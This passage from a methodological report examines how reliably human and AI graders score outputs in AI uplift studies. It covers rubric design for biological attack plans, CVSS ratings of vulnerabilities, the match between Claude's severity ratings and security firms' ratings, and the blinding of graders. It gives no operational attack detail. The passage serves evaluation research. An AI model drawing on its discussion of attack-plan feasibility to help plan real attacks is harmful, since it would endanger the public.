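Attack plans most resemble the research plans, since both are long, technical and open to judgement on many points. Attack plans may vary more in quality, which would raise the ICC. Even so, a research team without its own figures would be wiser to assume a single-grader ICC of 0.3 than 0.7. By the formula given earlier, the lower figure requires about 2.3 times as many participants.

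Researchers sometimes treat an expert panel's average score as the correct score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), did this with 48 answers to sensitive biology questions, which three biologists with doctorates had graded without a training module. If those biologists agreed only as well as the psychiatrists, their average had a reliability of about 0.53. Even a grader who judged every answer perfectly would then correlate with that average at only about 0.73.

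### When an early mistake ruins the rest

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, another RAND report (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists clarity and the sequence of steps among the problems in designing rubrics for laboratory protocols. The sequence matters because an early mistake can make all the later steps useless. As the first section described, OpenAI gave no points for later steps in a category once a participant had missed a preliminary one, whereas Gupta and colleagues had graders score each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded.

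A bread recipe shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose a recipe has five stages, worth two points each: activating the yeast, kneading, letting the dough rise, shaping the loaf and baking. The first recipe below tells the baker to stir the yeast into boiling water, which kills it, but is otherwise correct. The second is correct but vague throughout and earns one point per stage. The third is perfect except that it leaves out the baking.

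| Recipe | Later stages get no points after a failure | Each stage stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, otherwise perfect | 0 | 8 |
| Correct but vague | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect, but no baking | 8 | 8 |

The boiling-water recipe comes last under the strict rule and ties for first under the other rule. If two bakers each used a different rule, their ICC for these three recipes would be −0.10, even though they had found the same faults. The strict rule would rarely be this harsh in practice, because OpenAI applied it within each category of a rubric rather than to the whole answer.

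The rules also lead to different estimates of uplift. If an AI model corrects only the water temperature, the first recipe's score rises from 0 to 10 under the strict rule and from 8 to 10 under the other. If the model improves only the later stages of a recipe that still uses boiling water, the score does not rise under the strict rule.

Disputes about early steps also affect the total more under the strict rule. If one baker decides that the water is hot but not hot enough to kill the yeast, that judgment changes the total by ten points instead of two. A panel using the strict rule therefore needs to agree especially well on the first few steps, and graders with different specialities may not.

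A third approach is to subtract points for each fault. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a five-part, 100-point rubric for ordinary laboratory protocols. In one part, worth 30 points, graders take off 1, 2 or 4 points for each independent defect. They count each defect in only one part, which prevents them from disagreeing over whether to punish the same mistake twice. But a single fatal flaw barely lowers the total. A protocol that killed the yeast would lose at most 4 of the 30 points.

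If graders record a verdict on each step, researchers can calculate the score under each of these rules and report whether the conclusion changes, without choosing one rule in advance. Amazon's design covers part of this, because its graders also judged the chance that the whole plan would succeed, a judgment that does count an early failure. But the instructions did not require graders to record which steps were missing or wrong, or why. If two graders gave the same stage a 3 and a 7, the scores alone would not show whether they had seen different mistakes or judged the same mistake differently.

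### Short answers and skilled attackers

Amazon told graders to overlook brevity in some cases, although a missing crucial step still lowered the score. Each grader had to guess whether a brief plan came from a novice who didn't know the details or an expert who saw no need to explain them, as with a recipe that says "knead until ready."

How graders treat brevity affects the measured uplift when one arm writes more than the other, as the participants with GPT-4 did in OpenAI's trial. Suppose 60% of internet-only plans and 20% of AI-assisted plans are brief, and the plans are otherwise equally good. A grader who takes off one point for brevity will find an uplift of 0.4 points, while a grader who ignores brevity will find none. Padding can also raise scores. The rubric in *BioMARS 2.0* partly guards against this by taking off two points for each unrelated procedure a protocol develops.

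The answer to a question such as "How likely is this plan to succeed?" also depends on who would carry out the plan. A beginner who follows the boiling-water recipe exactly will almost certainly fail, while a professional baker would probably notice the mistake and correct it. A grader who pictures the beginner might therefore answer 0% and one who pictures the professional 90%, even though both know that boiling water kills yeast. The average, 45%, would be a poor estimate for either baker.

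The published rubrics make different assumptions about the attacker's skill. Anthropic's feasibility scale assumes a motivated expert. Amazon's graders estimated the chance that "the adversary" would succeed, and the published excerpts from their instructions do not state how much skill to assume. Participants in that trial wrote as a particular character with a small budget, so a grader who pictured that character would have been answering a different question from one who pictured a trained chemist. A rubric for AI uplift should also specify whether the attacker can keep consulting the model while carrying out the plan, since a beginner with a good assistant might catch the same mistakes as an expert.

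The name of a measure can mislead graders. Gupta and colleagues define "evasion likelihood" as the probability that security forces would stop the attacker. The grading instructions use the term "likelihood of interdiction", which matches the definition, so the graders probably understood it. But if they had seen only the name "evasion likelihood", one grader could have given a plan 90% and another 10% while agreeing on how likely the attacker was to be stopped.

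### Detailed checklists and overall impressions

One possible response to wording problems like these is a longer and more detailed rubric. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in education and concluded that graders score more consistently with a rubric, especially one that breaks the work into separate criteria, is specific to the task, and comes with examples or training. They did not find that a rubric makes scores valid by itself.

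Agreement also depends on the number of levels in the scale. Two graders who choose at random agree half the time on a pass-or-fail item and about 9% of the time on an 11-point scale. High percentage agreement is therefore easier to reach on a checklist than on a broad rating.

Separate criteria help partly because random errors on different items tend to cancel out when graders add up the points. That works only if graders judge each item separately. The psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the second rating added very little information to the first. Jafari and colleagues concluded that the experts had formed an overall impression of risk and applied it to both.

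Evidence from AI graders also favours simplicity. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of having an AI model score answers that people had already graded. Giving the model the whole rubric at once worked best, reducing its error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with other AI graders. Breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria consistently worked worse.

This does not show that vague rubrics are better. For the biology questions, the single rubric already listed up to 22 specific points, so the comparison tested splitting up the grading, not leaving out detail. People may also respond differently from AI models, since a tired person can lose track of a long list. To settle the question for attack plans, a researcher would have to randomly assign graders to a detailed or an overall rubric and have them score the same plans.

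The two graders in the poetry trial agreed without a long checklist, even though the interpretation scale covered depth and insight, which sound as subjective as anything in an attack plan. Working through real answers together may have helped them more than a longer list of criteria would have.

A more serious objection to checklists is that they can produce agreement by leaving out what matters. A checklist for bread recipes might ask whether the recipe gives quantities, a water temperature and a baking time. Two bakers would agree on every item, but a recipe that called for boiling water would pass, even though the water would kill the yeast.

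*BIABench* (2026) tests how well AI agents analyse microscope images. An expert cell biologist and an AI judge answered the same yes-or-no questions about each agent's work, and the biologist did not see the judge's answers beforehand. They agreed on 97% of the items marked critical. But the biologist failed only 8 of the 221 critical items, and the AI judge also failed only four of those 8. The published figures imply that the judge failed about three other items that the biologist passed. Kappa was 0.52, with a wide margin of error.

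The rubric mostly measured whether an agent had worked and reported professionally, and nearly every agent had. Scores were only weakly related to whether the analysis produced a good result, even when the biologist applied the rubric, so the AI judge alone cannot explain the weak relationship.

A checklist can include the right items if its writers know what usually goes wrong. The writers of a rubric for attack plans can list familiar errors, but an unusual plan may fail for a reason that nobody listed. An overall rating next to the checklist would help graders notice such cases. A plan that passes every item but gets a low overall rating deserves a second look, as does a plan that fails items but gets a high overall rating.

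### Mistakes, unclear rules and differences of view

When two graders differ, the right response depends on the cause. The table returns to the boiling-water recipe, except in the last row.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One baker overlooks the word "boiling" | Average more graders, or have someone read it again |
| Missing knowledge | One baker does not know that boiling water kills yeast | Have the bakers explain their scores, or test a sample of yeast |
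| Unclear rule | One baker gives points for later stages and the other does not | Add a sentence to the rubric and score the recipes again |
| Different view | One baker counts a dense loaf as a success and the other does not | Report both scores |

Averaging suits the first row best. In the last row, it produces a score that matches neither baker's view, which is Jafari and colleagues' main objection to averaging the psychiatrists' ratings. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, then reporting scores by approach. They also recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution or further human review.

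Asking graders for short reasons makes it easier to tell these causes apart. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of AI advice on privacy and security, did this with an AI grader. The model explained why it marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the researchers rewrote the criteria it had read differently than they had, until the match between its scores and theirs stopped improving. The same method would work with people, though rewriting a rubric until two graders agree can also remove a disagreement that was worth knowing about.

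Letting graders answer "cannot tell" also exposes bad items. In *BIABench*, the biologist skipped 13 of the 105 distinct items in at least half the cases where they came up. One was about whether the agent had respected the user's restrictions on tools, and it was included even when the user had set none. Graders who must choose yes or no on such an item will guess, and their guesses will look like disagreement about the work.

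Researchers can measure slips only if the same grader scores the same item twice. Jafari and colleagues did not collect repeat scores, so they cannot say how much of the low agreement came from psychiatrists who would have scored the same item differently a second time. C's scores on boundaries were too consistent to be slips, but the other factors are less clear.

Graders' differing perspectives probably explain less of their disagreement over attack plans than over mental health advice. One psychiatrist remarked that there is no blood test for a good response. An attack plan, however, would either work or not, so if two chemists disagree about whether a step would succeed under the same conditions, at least one is wrong. Perspective matters more when graders have to decide how large a risk is worth worrying about, or which kind of attacker to imagine. Estimates of how alert the police would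 be fall in between, because a correct answer exists, but there may be too little evidence to determine it.

### Specialists who disagree about the threat

Graders also have opinions about the danger before they read a plan. In a Delphi survey published in *Science*, Boddie and colleagues (2015) found that biosecurity specialists disagreed widely about how likely a large biological attack was. A specialist who thinks such attacks are almost impossible will probably give most plans a low chance of success before reading them closely.

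These starting points can determine whether a trial finds uplift. Suppose two graders agree that AI help multiplies a plan's odds of success by 2.5. If the first gives an internet-only plan a 1% chance of working, the AI-assisted plan gets about 2.5%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. If the second starts from 10%, the AI-assisted plan gets about 22%, a gain of 12 points. Amazon's rule requires a gain of ten points on a percentage scale, so only the second grader's estimates meet it, even though both graders agree on how much the AI helped. Researchers could avoid this by comparing odds as well as percentages.

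The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity in 2025 about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Medians do not show how far apart the estimates were, but the experts' backgrounds varied. 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity and 17% only in laboratory biology.

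The same survey shows that specialists can largely agree on a question with a right answer and still get it wrong. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but testing in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it.

A later study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range after they had seen the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. If the trial results caused this, some of the earlier disagreement came from a lack of information. But the forecasters saw both at once, so the change may have come from seeing one another's forecasts. Dalkey's students also moved closer together after seeing the group's answers, with little gain in accuracy.

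Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did, so specialist knowledge alone was not enough to make people good at prediction. Graders who estimate a plan's chance of success need both specialist knowledge and forecasting skill. A research team could test forecasting skill by asking candidate graders to predict the results of harmless laboratory procedures before they score any plans.

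## Grading vulnerability reports and exploits

An exploit can be tested safely, unlike a biological attack plan. But a test does not settle how dangerous the underlying flaw is, and security specialists often disagree about that.

### What a test run can settle

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested how often two Anthropic models could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Nobody had to score the attempts, so grader disagreement could not have affected the result.

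Software can also confirm some flaws without an exploit. A standard tool detects memory-handling errors while a program runs. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs of this kind that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. The tool is less useful when nothing crashes. For example, if a program lets one user read another's files, someone still has to decide whether its designers intended that.

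A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a small mistake can stop otherwise sound code from working. An uplift study that counted only working exploits would give zero both to a participant who made one such mistake and to a participant who wrote nothing. In another test, Carlini and colleagues used a finer scale, grading the worst crash a model caused on five levels, from a basic crash to full control of the program.

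### How CVSS builds a rating

A test run doesn't show how much a flaw matters, so most organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Severity here means how serious the flaw is, not how harsh the grader is. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*).

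| Metric | What the rater decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where an attacker can reach the flaw | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None, required |
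| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack exposes data, alters data or disrupts the service | None, low, high |

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, those up to 6.9 medium, those up to 8.9 high, and anything from 9.0 critical. Each option has a fixed weight. When the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

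exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

In CVSS v3.1, the attack vector metric has a weight of 0.85 for a network attack and 0.55 for a local one. Wunder and colleagues used two flaws, one in Google Chrome and one in Adobe Acrobat, whose official ratings differ only on this metric. The Chrome flaw has an exploitability score of 2.8 and an overall score of 8.8, while the Acrobat flaw has scores of 1.8 and 7.8.

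A different formula applies when the scope changes, and it usually gives a higher score. One database flaw in the same study has an official score of 7.2 (high). A rater who marked the scope as changed but otherwise gave the official answers would get 9.1 (critical).

FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk, because the base score leaves out factors such as how much money or how many lives depend on the software. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that the categories other systems gave the same flaws matched those of CVSS no more often than chance (kappa between −0.01 and 0.01). This is mostly a difference in what the systems measure, since some of them estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw.

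### Specialists who rated the same flaws

Shoufan and Damiani, in *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* (2017), asked 20 security experts to rate how much protection radio links between drones and the ground needed for confidentiality, integrity and availability in 45 scenarios. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was between 0.14 and 0.20. Agreement was higher where most experts thought tight security was necessary.

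Fourteen of the 20 experts tended to favour a particular rating, and the other six agreed with each other more closely. Shoufan and Damiani suggested testing candidates on practice problems and looking for subsets of the panel that agree, though the members of such a subset may share a mistake. They also found that adding experts beyond ten did not improve agreement, but a larger panel still gives a more reliable average. With a single-expert reliability of 0.17, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of about 0.67 for ten experts and 0.80 for twenty.

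Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who were using CVSS at work and had each of them score four flaws from a set of eight. They focused on three metrics that experienced raters had called troublesome. The table shows how many users gave the answer that matched FIRST's guidance, and Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect.

| Metric | Flaw | Gave the official answer | Finn's coefficient |
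|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Google Chrome | About 70% | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat | About 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack vector | Banking app | About 60% | 0.75 |
| User interaction | Web page, victim follows a bad link | 76% | 0.25 |
| User interaction | Web page, victim visits an affected page | 58% | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five flaws | About 40% or 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The 0.75 is less impressive than it looks because most of the disagreement about the banking app was between "network" and "adjacent network", which Finn's coefficient counts as a small difference.

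The scope answers were the worst. About 60% of users answered "unchanged" for every flaw, including the two whose official answer was "changed", so their answers gave almost no information about the flaw.

These differences affected the final ratings. One of the web page flaws is officially rated medium. Of the 97 users who rated it, 3 arrived at none, 3 at low, 49 at medium, 31 at high and 11 at critical. Two users picked at random would have given the same rating only 37% of the time, but ratings within one level of each other 80% of the time.

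Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official guide while scoring were more accurate. About 30% of the users had never read it. A study that needs graders for exploit reports may therefore gain more from giving them the guide than from recruiting the most senior people available.

Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them, and 68% of these users changed at least one severity rating. By my count from the published figures, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The near-even split suggests that raters were inconsistent, rather than stricter or more lenient than before. The study of psychiatrists had no repeat scoring of this kind, which shows that much of the disagreement found between two raters can also appear when one rater scores the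 same flaw twice. However, Wunder and colleagues chose flaws that people argue about, so ratings of ordinary flaws are probably steadier.

Tighter procedures may help graders agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They practised on two examples, then answered the CVSS questions and ten others without working out a score. The severity levels calculated from their answers matched 92.3% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance. Hiding the score may have helped, because one participant in Wunder and colleagues' study admitted choosing an answer to force a low score.

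### Organisations that rate the same flaws

Disagreement is also common in the official records. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scores many flaws that a software company or other authorised body has already scored. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the two sets of scores and found that they differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws (61%). When the scores differed, software vendors tended to rate flaws about 1.2 points higher than the database did, and security researchers about 1.1 points lower.

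Some organisations also gave inconsistent answers. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws with the same description, type and affected product. Microsoft had given different answers within 75 of its 159 groups, and Cisco within 4 of its 41. Companies often reuse standard descriptions, so some flaws in the same group may have been different.

Two raters can give the same flaw different ratings and both be right if they have different systems in mind. For example, one version of an operating system may turn on a protection that another leaves off, which makes the flaw less dangerous on the first. A study can avoid this by specifying the system the attacker is targeting.

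The odds of a disagreement were also about eight times higher when the other organisation published its score before the national database did than when the database published first. This may be because some organisations copy the database's score, or lean towards it, when they can see it. Zhang and colleagues could not test this directly, because organisations that score first may also have different information.

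### Anthropic's 198 reports

Anthropic published agreement figures for software flaws but not for its biology trials. Carlini and colleagues reported that professional security contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues used these figures to support an estimate that the model had found thousands more high- and critical-severity flaws.

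Anthropic sent its highest-severity bugs to the contractors first, so most of the 198 reports were probably high or critical, which by itself would raise percent agreement. Carlini and colleagues did not publish a breakdown by severity, so outside readers cannot calculate kappa.

They also did not say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a guide to its later figures, states that Claude's rating goes on the report before any outside review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says reviewers reproduce each flaw and then re-assess its severity. Both suggest, but do not confirm, that the reviewers could see the model's rating. Seeing it could have a large effect on agreement. If experts working alone would have matched Claude on 70% of reports, but accepted its rating on two-thirds of the rest, the published figure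 would be 90%.

There is also no sign that two people rated the same report independently. The 89% is Claude's rate of agreement with one reviewer per report, so it is unclear whether the other 11% were errors by Claude or the usual differences between people.

Agreement within one level is an easy standard to meet. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to only 60% of the controls but were within one level of each other on 96.7%.

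### The larger comparison

In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a breakdown of 1,868 findings that Claude and an outside security firm had both rated.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Exact agreement was 88.0%, and 97.9% of the ratings were within one level, almost the same as for the 198 reports. Kappa works out at 0.78, so the exact agreement is well above chance. The within-one-level figure is much less informative, because a model that labelled every finding "high" without reading it would have been within one level of the firms' ratings 97.1% of the time, though it would have matched their ratings exactly only 65% of the time.

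Agreement was weakest at the top of the scale, where the firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements, which Anthropic attributes to the firms' knowledge of each project's own rules. The many downgrades also show that reviewers who saw Claude's rating did not simply approve it.

Selection probably raised the agreement. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, but the table covers only those that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers or planned to report, and Anthropic prioritizes severe ones. A finding that a firm downgraded from high to low was therefore less likely to appear. Figures from May 2026 support this explanation. By then, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, and rated 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical. In the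 November table, the firms gave one of those two ratings to 96% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Newer models may account for some of the improvement, but the April figure for the 198 reports was already close to November's.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected to the original figure because the public did not know how often the model had flagged sound code. Anthropic has since partly answered this objection. By November, the firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without that review.

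Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's public list gives severity ratings without the CVSS answers behind them, so readers can't tell whether Claude and a firm disagreed about, for example, user interaction, or whether they even used the same scale. Publishing the answers would do little harm once the flaws are public.

The model's own ratings also vary. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes tests in which the same prompt produced different severity rankings on different runs. A better comparison would take a few hundred randomly chosen findings, hide Claude's ratings, and have two firms rate each finding independently. Claude would also rate each finding several times. Readers could then see whether Claude matched the firms as closely as the firms matched each other.

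### How maintainers judge AI-written reports

Software maintainers usually make the final judgment on a flaw. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally defers to maintainers who disagree with it about severity. Maintainers know their own code, but they also have to handle a large number of reports, many written with AI.

curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how quickly the quality of those reports has changed. The project stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026, after the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

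In *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), Liu, Lyu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. They identified 3,000 in which AI had helped find the bug or prepare the report, or in which maintainers suspected it had. Most of these concerned ordinary bugs, not security flaws. About 51% of the AI-involved reports were highly complete, compared with 34% of the others. But when Liu and colleagues left out undecided cases and compared reports from the same project and quarter, they found that maintainers had confirmed both kinds at nearly the same rate.

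Good writing was a poor guide to whether a bug was real. Reports had higher odds of being valid when people had used AI to reproduce the bug (odds ratio 2.25), but using AI to write the report made no clear difference. Maintainers still had to check the AI's work, since they rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproduction instructions, compared with 5.1% of others. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that the hard part is now working out whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw. In an uplift study, graders who reward clear, complete exploit reports could find uplift even if AI had improved only the writing. Running the exploits before scoring the reports would catch much of this.

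Whether undecided reports are counted can also change the result. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Maintainers confirmed 70% of all the reports, or 95% of those they had decided on.

Liu and colleagues worked from one overall verdict per report, so these results don't measure how well maintainers agree. The maintainers could often tell that a reporter had used AI, so some verdicts may reflect the maintainers' opinions of AI as well as the evidence for the bug.

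## Hiding from graders which plans had AI help

Blinding graders to which plans had AI help is meant to keep their opinions of AI, like the software maintainers', from affecting the scores. OpenAI and Amazon both blinded their graders, but their published accounts of the scoring don't describe any test of whether the blinding worked.

### Trials with two sets of assessors

The best evidence on what happens without blinding comes from medicine. In some clinical trials, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, so differences between their verdicts come from the assessors, not the patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The assessors gave yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required judgement.

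For each trial, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, one from each set of verdicts, by dividing the odds of failure among treated patients by the odds in the comparison group. The unblinded odds ratio averaged 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so treatments looked better to assessors who knew who had received them. If half the patients in a comparison group fail to recover, and blinded assessors find that the treatment halves the odds of failure, they would record failure in 33% of treated patients. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would record it in about 24%.

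Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the comparison groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. If they had been equally lenient towards both, the leniency would largely have cancelled out, as a grader's severity does when the grader scores every plan.

In a typical trial, the two sets of assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A panel can therefore agree fairly well and still distort a comparison if its few errors mostly favour one arm.

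The same team later examined 16 trials in which assessors scored patients on a scale, much as graders score plans. Unblinded scores exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, a figure that *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also reports. A true effect of 0.5 shrinks to 0.26 when one grader as unreliable as the psychiatrists scores the plans, so the bias is nearly as large as the effect that remains. The trial with the largest bias used a scale with a reported intraclass correlation of 0.87, so a reliable scale did not prevent bias.

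Other studies have found less exaggeration. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded trials with other trials that were unblinded and found no average difference. Trials that differ in blinding may also differ in other ways, and the researchers still recommended blinding as a safeguard. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies that, like the 2012 one, compared assessors within the same trials. The average ratio was 0.86, a smaller exaggeration than 0.64, but chance would rarely produce it.

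The medical figures show how much knowing the treatment can change a judgement, but the direction of the bias may differ for attack plans. Doctors usually hope a new treatment works. A grader who has publicly warned about AI may expect a large uplift, while one whose client wants to release a model may hope for none. Even in medicine, the ratio for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so some unblinded assessors made the treatment look worse.

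### Whether readers recognise AI-written text

Removing the arm's name from a plan does not blind a grader who can recognise AI writing. Most people can't recognise it reliably. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written descriptions of people with 50% to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. It also describes an experiment in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated AI-written and human-written news texts as almost equally likely to have come from a machine.

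Knowing the subject doesn't help people much in telling AI-written text from human-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on this, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. Experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery also struggled to tell which research abstracts in their own field were written by AI.

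Experience of writing with AI matters much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked readers to tell articles by journalists from an equal number by AI models given the same headlines, all under 1,000 words. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing did no better than chance, though they were confident in their answers. Five who often used it were right almost every time, without any training or feedback, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

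| Readers | AI-written texts identified | Human-written texts identified |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | 57% | 64% |
| Four readers who didn't write with AI | 57% | About 48% |
| Five readers who often wrote with AI | 93% | 97% |

The frequent users noticed words that AI models overuse, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Paraphrasing the AI articles did not fool them as a group. But one of the five, who had recognised 87% of the articles by GPT-4o, recognised only 17% of those by the newer o1-Pro. This reader had relied too much on signs of informality, and recognised none of the o1-Pro articles written to sound human. Someone who is good at recognising one model's writing may therefore fail to recognise a newer model's.

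A larger, later test suggests that the result holds beyond five people and beyond English. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators working in nine languages averaged 87.6% accuracy.

Attack plans may be harder to recognise than these texts, since participants can mix their own writing with the model's. But a plan may also run to many pages, which gives a reader more clues. More specialists write with AI every year, so a panel is increasingly likely to include someone who can tell which plans had AI help. If other graders on the panel can't tell, some of the disagreement between them will come from that difference.

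AI graders are even harder to blind. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked 72 models who had written each of 860 documents and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the writer 55% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time about the writer and 97% of the time about the ideas. Hiding from an AI grader which plans had AI help may have worked when OpenAI used one to check its scores in 2024, but it probably wouldn't now.

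### What a label does to a score

People tend to think less of writing when they learn that AI helped produce it. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people judged identical creative writing as less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed AI had assisted. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read AI-written messages, such as an apology. Some had no information about the source, some believed a person had written the messages, some knew that AI had, and some heard that it could be either. Knowing that AI had written a message lowered its ratings.

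Unlike technical plans, stories and apologies depend on sincerity. The penalty for known AI help could therefore be smaller for attack plans, or even become a bonus, because a grader might score a plan higher if they believe a capable model checked the chemistry.

Without labels, people often like AI text at least as much as human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which readers rated AI-written poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty but identified their origin only 46.6% of the time. SmarterX describes a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred passages by Claude Opus 4.5 to those by well-known authors. Critics objected that readers can tell little about a whole work from a few sentences out of context, and for the same reason these results are weak evidence about 30-page plans.

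The same plan could therefore gain points from a grader who likes its style without recognising the AI's help, and lose points from one who does recognise it.

### Recognition, length and polish

AI can change a plan's score in at least three ways without making the plan more likely to work. A grader may recognise the AI's style and react to it. The plan may be longer, giving the grader more details to reward. It may be better written and organised, which can make weak science seem sound.

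These biases can partly cancel out. Suppose AI help makes plans better by 0.5 points, extra length adds 0.4 and polish adds 0.3, while graders who recognise AI writing take off 0.6. The measured uplift is 0.6 points, which is close to the true 0.5 only by accident. A panel that doesn't recognise AI writing would measure 1.2 points for the same plans, and a panel split evenly between the two kinds of grader would measure 0.9. Researchers who repeated the study with a different panel might conclude that the model had improved.

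Length is the easiest of the three to measure. AI help made texts longer in OpenAI's trial, but it doesn't always. For *IdeaLens* (2026), 17 computer scientists wrote stories from outlines of AI-written stories. Their versions averaged 837 words, while the model's averaged 502 because the researchers had asked it for 500. Instructions can therefore affect length more than the writer does, and giving every participant in a trial the same word limit will remove much of the difference.

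A word limit also has a drawback, because an internet-only participant with ten pages of good notes must cut some of them, while a participant whose model summarises well will lose less. Adjusting the scores for length afterwards is worse. Some plans are longer because they contain more of the necessary steps, so the adjustment would remove part of the real uplift along with the bias.

### Forms, edits and rewriting

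Amazon's fixed structure and its removal of tell-tale remarks are easy to adopt and worth copying. Participants in medical trials can also reveal which group they were in. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which assessors' guesses about who had received the treatment were associated with who actually had, perhaps because of things participants had said.

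Deleting remarks doesn't change the style of the text, though. A fixed structure can also provide some of the help the trial is meant to measure. If one of the model's main benefits is reminding people of a stage they would have forgotten, the internet-only arm gets the same reminder from a form with a heading for every stage, and measured uplift will be too low.

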